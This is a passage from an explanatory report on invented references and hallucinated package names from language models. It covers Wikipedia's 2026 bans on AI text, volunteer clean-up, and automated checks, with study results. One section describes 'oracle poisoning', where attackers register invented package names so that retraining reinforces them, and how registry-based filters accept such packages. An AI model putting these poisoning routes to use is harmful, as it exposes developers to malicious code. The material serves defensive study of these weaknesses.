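On March 20, 2026, editors of the English edition accepted a much broader rule. The rule, quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, prohibits using language models "to generate or rewrite article content", except for translation and basic corrections to one's own writing. The previous guideline had banned only new articles written from scratch by AI, according to Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026). The ban was still in force in October, when IBTimes UK covered it in *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026).

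The ban matters for invented references mainly because it moves the burden of proof. Previously, a person could generate ten references in a minute and leave somebody else to spend an afternoon looking for them. Now an editor who is reasonably certain that a model wrote a passage can remove it without showing which sentences or sources are wrong, and anyone who wants it back has to show that it meets Wikipedia's standards.

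Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content lets volunteers undo contributions from across an editor's whole record without reviewing each one. The editor must have been blocked for AI use, become inactive, or admitted to using AI and agreed to the clean-up, or other editors must agree that removal is appropriate. The contributions must also fit the timing and pattern of edits that a model very likely wrote.

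| Route to deleting an article | When it applies | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| Speedy deletion under G15 | Clear signs of unreviewed model output | None |
| Proposed deletion of AI text | The only significant contributor meets the conditions for presumptive removal | 5 days, if nobody objects |
| Deletion discussion | Editors consider the article unsuitable | Usually 7 days |

Presumptive removal will sometimes delete accurate text and real references. The guideline permits this and lets anyone restore the material after checking all of it. The loss seems acceptable, because the person who restores a reference must look at the source, and it may be that nobody had done so before.

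The ban on generated text still lets editors use a model for other tasks, and the guide notes that some use AI tools to find citations for existing text. If an editor writes a paragraph and adds a reference that a chatbot invented, the paragraph does not break the ban. The reference does violate the older rule that readers must be able to verify what they read, but editors can enforce that rule only once someone notices the reference is fake.

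### The volunteers who do the checking

WikiProject AI Cleanup does most of this work. Editors founded the group in 2023 after they noticed similar unnatural phrases in different articles and reproduced them with ChatGPT. According to 林, its members look for suspicious wording, check whether the cited sources support the text, and use the page history to find who added it. They then check that person's other edits, since someone who pasted in one invented reference may well have added more. They take difficult cases to a public noticeboard.

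The scale of the problem is uncertain. *Wikipedia tightens rules to combat AI-generated errors*, which summarises a *Washington Post* report, states that hundreds of articles are labelled as possibly containing AI text and that 5% of new English pages in August 2024 contained AI text. Neither figure measures how many references are invented. Another founding member of the project told 404 Media that "a lot" of AI content undoubtedly goes unnoticed.

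Invented sources may now be easier to catch than real sources that don't support the claims they are cited for. Ross told Wiki Education's audience that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail to connect a particular claim to a source that supports it. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, reported that he had always found at least one unsupported statement in student text that a detector had flagged as AI-written. This doesn't establish an error rate, because he was looking for faults in work already under suspicion, and human writing can fail the same test.

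AI-written passages in an article about the beetle *Estola albosignata* cited German and French sources that exist but are off topic. The French one is about a different kind of animal. A link checker would have accepted both, so somebody had to read them or have them translated to find the problem.

### Other languages and other wikis

The German edition banned AI text about a month before the English edition did. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* reports that the ban passed by 208 votes to 108 in February 2026 and covers discussion pages as well as articles. Repeat offenders can be blocked permanently, but translation and research are exempt. The German edition also holds back most newcomers' edits until an experienced editor approves them, but this review is meant to catch obvious vandalism, and reviewers do not have to check sources.

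The Chinese edition is less organised. 林 found that it also has a clean-up project, but that parts of its pages were still placeholders in October 2026.

French editors face a related problem on a larger scale. The news site Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated, and LaLIST's *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that Wikipedia contained more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them. The pages exist, so these references are not fabricated, and checking that the links work would not reveal that the sites are AI-generated. But a site that automatically rewrites other people's text could complete the citogenesis loop without a journalist, by repeating a false claim from Wikipedia on a page that an editor later cites.

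*IA et faux médias* (Truong, 2026) reports that Wikimedia France, an association that supports Wikipedia, is working with Next on a moderation tool for such sources. Volunteers plan to clean up references to 31 of the sites in December 2026, one site per day. Most of the references will still be there in January unless those 31 sites account for a large share of them.

There is much less evidence about wikis other than Wikipedia. Wikis that copy Wikipedia's articles also copy the references, and a small wiki may have nobody to look for invented ones.

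## Can automated checks tell an invented identifier from a real one?

Software can reliably check whether a registry contains a name. This catches most invented identifiers, but only until someone registers the name or an index lists the reference. Language models are much worse at checking, and in two tests they did no better than chance. In the systems that almost never invent a reference, the model chooses a numbered record and ordinary code writes out the details.

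### When an existence check confirms an invention

Strangers registered about 1% of the invented package names that Churilov followed for six months. Checking whether a name exists in the registry would still have rejected the other 99%, but those names would only have produced an error message anyway. The check would have accepted the registered names, which are the ones that can do harm.

A reference can similarly pass a check once an index lists it. Xu and colleagues found a 2024 security paper that cited an article about using thermal maps to detect tampered computer chips. Google Scholar has only a stub record for the article, and the volume and page numbers don't fit the journal. The same group of researchers keeps citing it, so it may be an internal document instead of a model's invention. A program that checks only whether Google Scholar has an entry would accept the reference in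 either case.

Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026) explain in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* why existence checks also look better in tests than they are. Researchers usually count a name as invented if it is missing from the registry on the day of the test. An existence check flags names by the same rule, so it gets a perfect score by definition. Such a test can't reveal a missed attack, because it counts every registered name as real.

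### Training and filtering with the registry as judge

The same weakness affects methods that use the registry to improve a model. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, retrained two open-weight coding models in four steps:

1. The model writes code and lists the packages that the code needs.
2. A program looks up each name in a saved copy of PyPI's list.
3. Training makes the listed names more likely and the unlisted ones less likely, while keeping the rest of the text close to what the model wrote before.
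4. When a prompt stops producing inventions, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and the process starts again.

In the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, the share of invented packages fell from 21.23% to 2.56%, and the average score on coding tests rose slightly. In the larger model, the share fell from 27.75% to 6.13%, but the coding score dropped by about four points. The researchers trained on only 20 prompts, chosen because they led to many invented packages, and tested on 40 rewordings of the same prompts. The results show that the improvement holds when the prompts are reworded, but not that it extends to new programming tasks.

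If an attacker registers an invented name before the researchers save their copy of the list, step 3 makes the model more likely to produce that name. Spracklen and colleagues call this *oracle poisoning* and note that nothing in the process would reveal it. They recommend auditing the saved list first, so somebody still has to separate genuine packages from planted ones. Churilov's 1% suggests that few names would be affected, but an attacker would already control them.

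Filtering a model's output has the same limit. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that watches for an installation command as the model writes. When the model starts a package name, the software blocks any continuation that can't lead to a name on an approved list, and it lets the name end only when it exactly matches a listed one. With PyPI's 700,000 or more names, this adds 0.05 to 0.3 seconds to an answer. The rate of non-existent packages fell to zero for all five models tested, because the software lets the model write only listed names.

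A name on the list can still be the wrong one. One invented name that Liu and colleagues discuss is `google-protobuf`; the real package is `protobuf`. Under this filter, a model that has already written `google-` can't go back, so it may have to finish with another package whose name begins that way. If the list is a plain copy of PyPI, a malicious package passes once the copy includes it. Liu and colleagues also allow for a list that an organisation has selected itself, which would be much safer but would need maintaining.

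### Asking a model to check

Xu and colleagues asked 13 models to judge 100 references each, one at a time. Half the references were valid and half were invalid. The models were right 38% of the time on average, and only one, Baidu's ERNIE, did better than 50%. It scored 56% by rejecting nearly everything, catching all 50 invalid references but accepting only six of the 50 valid ones.

The 38% result is odd, because a model guessing at random should get about half right. On average, the models correctly accepted 30% of the valid references and correctly rejected 46% of the invalid ones. If every reply was a clear verdict, they rejected valid references more often than invalid ones. The valid references may have been unusually obscure, since they came from an audit in which people mainly checked references that software had already flagged. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers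 turned on web search through an outside service that may not have activated each company's own tools. A current chatbot with good search would probably score higher than 38%, but this result gives little reason to trust one.

Yuan and colleagues ran a similar test with the names of agent skills. They asked seven models whether each name existed and measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of two rates:

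balanced accuracy = (share of real names accepted + share of invented names rejected) / 2

A model that always answers "no" scores 50%, however many of the names are invented. When judging names from their own answers, the models rejected 91% of the invented ones but accepted only 10% of the real ones, for a score of 51%. They scored 53% on names from other models.

A model's approval was only weak evidence that a name was real. The accuracy figures imply that about 27% of the names in the first test were invented. Among the names that a model accepted, 22.7% were invented. A user who installed only approved skills would have been hardly any safer than one who ignored the model's verdicts.

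Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model reviews a name with the same knowledge it used to produce it, which would explain why asking it to check the name again helps so little. In another test, they told four open-weight models to remove from their own answers any skill they couldn't verify. The share of invented names fell from 40.8% to 33.2%, mostly because the models stopped answering. For one model the share rose to 65.0%, although it recommended nothing for 99.3% of the prompts.

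#### Web search can find the wrong evidence

Search gives a model information it lacked when it produced the name, but the model still has to interpret the results. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to locate "Education governance and datafication", the nonexistent article attributed to Ben Williamson. ChatGPT replied that the article existed and pointed to a page on another journal's website that only cited it.

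The paid version sometimes found the social media post that had exposed the reference as false, and answered correctly. With other wordings of the question, it concluded that the reference was real. The outcome seems to depend on which page the model finds and whether it distinguishes a copy of a paper from a mention of it. Librarians would look for the article in the journal's own contents or compare the DOI's record with the title. Tay is unsure whether models can learn to do this reliably.

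#### Agreement between models

An automated check can compare the output of several models without consulting a registry. Yuan and colleagues found that accepting a skill only if two systems had named it would remove 92.8% of the distinct invented names, but would keep only 44.8% of the real ones. Requiring three systems would remove over 98% of the invented names and keep 21.9% of the real ones.

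The 92.8% somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because the invented names that systems share also come up more often. They account for 15.3% of all invented recommendations, so requiring two systems to agree would remove about 85% of the invented recommendations users see. Voting would work worse for packages, where 104 invented names would pass even a unanimous vote of Churilov's five models.

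Related models are especially poor checks on each other. *Names Can Hurt* describes a coding assistant that passed a request to a larger Llama model when a smaller one kept producing suspicious package names. The larger model produced acceptable code in only 14 of 85 cases, and the two models often invented the same names. A model from another company might do better, but the researchers did not test one.

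### Choosing from a catalogue

Giving the model a list of real names before it answers works far better than asking it to check afterwards. Yuan and colleagues built a searchable catalogue of real skills and their descriptions. For each prompt, a program found the ten skills whose descriptions were closest in meaning and told the model to recommend only from those. They tested this on 2,000 prompts with the same four open-weight models:

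| Defence | Share of recommended names that were invented | Prompts with no recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 73.9% |
| Model reviews its own answer | 33.2% | 87.4% |
| Catalogue | 3.2% | 68.0% |
| Catalogue, then review | 2.7% | 79.4% |

The catalogue didn't reduce the share of invented names to zero because the models still wrote the names themselves. One model, Granite 3.3, invented 10% of its names despite the instruction.

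The models rarely found the right skill. When a correct answer existed, the best of the four named it 16.0% of the time with the catalogue. The figures do not really support Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that the defence improves safety but reduces usefulness. The models answered slightly more often with the catalogue than without it. The two weakest models named the right skill much more often (up from 1.7% to 12.9% and from 2.2% to 15.4%), while the two strongest did so less often (down from 16.5% to 10.0% and from 20.7% to 16.0%). Averaged over all four, the rate rose from about 10% to 14%.

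The models were already bad at this task, and a catalogue of real names helped little. The right skill may not have been among the ten, or the model may have chosen another. Some of the "wrong" answers may also have been useful, because the test accepted only one exact name even though several skills in the catalogue could do the same job.

Retrieval has helped much less with packages than with skills. Liu and colleagues mention an experiment in which adding real package names to the prompt reduced one model's rate of invented packages only from 16.14% to 12.24%. The strict instruction to use only retrieved skills may explain the difference.

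### Letting the model write only record numbers

Scholarly search tools such as Consensus and Undermind can go further by never letting the model write a reference. The companies don't publish all the details, but Tay describes the general method:

1. The tool searches an index of scholarly works and gives each record it retrieves a label, such as R1 or R2.
2. The model reads the records and drafts an answer. After each claim it writes only a label, with no title, author or DOI.
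3. A short program compares every label in the draft with the list from step 1. If the model has written R57 and the search returned 20 records, the program rejects the draft and the model tries again.
4. Once every label matches, the program replaces each one with the full reference from the record and adds a link.

A model can still make up a label in step 2, but the program can easily catch it by checking it against the complete list of valid labels. No such list exists for everything a model might write in a title. The same design would presumably have removed the last 3.2% of invented skill names, because the program would have copied each name from the catalogue.

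The method needs a fixed collection of records, so a chatbot that searches the open web can't easily use it. A program can verify a web page's address, but the page may only mention the paper in question, whereas an entry in a scholarly index is supposed to describe the paper itself.

The limited evidence available supports the method. Tay's test of Consensus and Undermind found no invented references, but with a sample of only 100, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Tay also cites two 2024 studies, one a master's thesis, that found essentially no invented references from dedicated tools such as Elicit and SciSpace.

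The program copies whatever the index contains, so small errors get through, and a fake paper in the index would too. In Tay's test, 14 of the 93 references that a checking service confidently matched had a minor mistake, usually in the year or the journal. One of the other references was missing a word from its title, which read "Unseen" instead of "Cite Unseen".

### Adding a package's age and publisher

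A lookup will always succeed for a registered name, so some detectors also examine the package's record for signs that it is new or neglected.

The detector by Hillah and colleagues reports how likely a package is to be a problem instead of simply passing or failing it. A name missing from PyPI gets a probability of 0.98. If the name exists but somebody registered it within the past 180 days, the detector looks for three warning signs:

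| Warning sign in a recently registered package | Probability |
|---|---|
| Only one release | 0.40 |
| No author named | 0.30 |
| Description empty or a single word | 0.25 |

If several signs apply, it uses the highest figure. These three numbers are the researchers' own judgement, but the detector can revise them. It treats the 0.30 as if people had already reviewed ten such packages and found three bad ones. If they then review k more and find all of them legitimate, the probability becomes

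3 / (10 + k)

After one harmless package it is 0.27, and after 20 it is 0.10.

Hillah and colleagues tested the detector on 1,734 pieces of code from six models. Using the registry alone, it raised 225 alarms, of which 95.6% were correct, and caught 88.1% of the invented names. Adding the warning signs produced ten more alarms but caught no more invented names, so the share of correct alarms fell to 91.5%.

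All ten extra alarms count as mistakes only because the answer key marks any registered name as real. They involved two new packages, neither of which the researchers judged malicious. The alarms are also poor evidence about invention, because the models were using packages that the prompts had requested by name. The test therefore shows that the detector can flag a new package, but not that it can tell dangerous packages from harmless ones.

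The detector in *Names Can Hurt* mostly checks whether a package has maintainers and a GitHub link. In the researchers' tests, its average F1 score was 0.98, where 1 means no missed inventions and no false alarms. A one-line rule using the same two facts scored 0.99. But the test sets contained only two to twelve invented names per model. If most of those names were unregistered, they had no maintainers or GitHub link, and the scores are little evidence of how well either check would catch packages that an attacker has published under invented names.

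The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could fake these details. Adding a GitHub link takes a minute, and an attacker can wait until the package is old enough to pass any age check. Legitimate new packages also look suspicious for months, and PyPI's public data often doesn't list a project's maintainers.

False alarms matter because registered inventions are so rare. In Churilov's study, roughly 4% of package mentions were invented, and about 1% of the invented names were later registered. If those names came up as often as the rest, the share of mentions with an invented name that now exists would be

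0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004

or four in 10,000. A detector that caught all four but wrongly flagged 1% of real packages would raise nearly 100 false alarms with them. Hillah and colleagues accordingly intend a score of 0.30 to prompt a human review and not to block the installation. In ordinary programming such a detector may rarely find anything. The six models invented no packages at all in 1,134 answers to realistic tasks, which mostly called for well-known libraries.

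The age check could be more useful if it compared the package's registration date with the cutoff date of the model's training data. If a model recommends a package newer than that cutoff without searching, it can't have learned the name in training, so it either made the name up or took it from the prompt. This test would not flag a new package that a developer chose independently, and an attacker can't defeat it by adding a GitHub link. It would miss malicious packages that already existed when the model was trained.

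### Checking that it is the thing meant

An invented reference with an unrelated paper's DOI passes a check that the DOI exists, but it should fail if a program compares the reference with the DOI's record. The service that Tay used compares the title, first author, year and journal.

Comparing titles alone separates references in published papers from those written by language models fairly well. Xu and colleagues' software scores how similar each title is to the closest title it finds, with 1 meaning identical. Only 0.4% of references from published papers scored 0.9 or less, compared with 50.3% of those written by models.

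However, the software also rejects real papers when a citation gets the title wrong. Sixteen conference papers cite "AugMix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift". AugMix is a real 2020 paper, but its title is different, and the wrong version seems to come from the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers. A program that also compared the authors, year and conference could recognise the paper and correct the title instead of reporting the paper as invented.

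Even a perfect match doesn't show that the paper supports the sentence that cites it. A model using numbered records can cite R1 for a claim that came from R2, or exaggerate what R1 found. Tay mentions a newer tool, SemanticCite, that reads the full text and classifies each claim as supported, partially supported, unsupported or uncertain. Such tools usually rely on language models, so they can misclassify claims too.

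Package names are harder to check this way because they contain so little information. A reference has a title, authors, a year and a journal, and a program can test whether they belong together. The command `pip install tabula` gives only a package name, and that package exists. A checker can't detect that the programmer needed `tabula-py` without information about the task.

An automated check also has to search the right registry. One system in Yuan and colleagues' study recommended `eslint-config-prettier` as a skill, but that is the name of an npm package for formatting code, so a lookup on npm would wrongly confirm that the skill exists.
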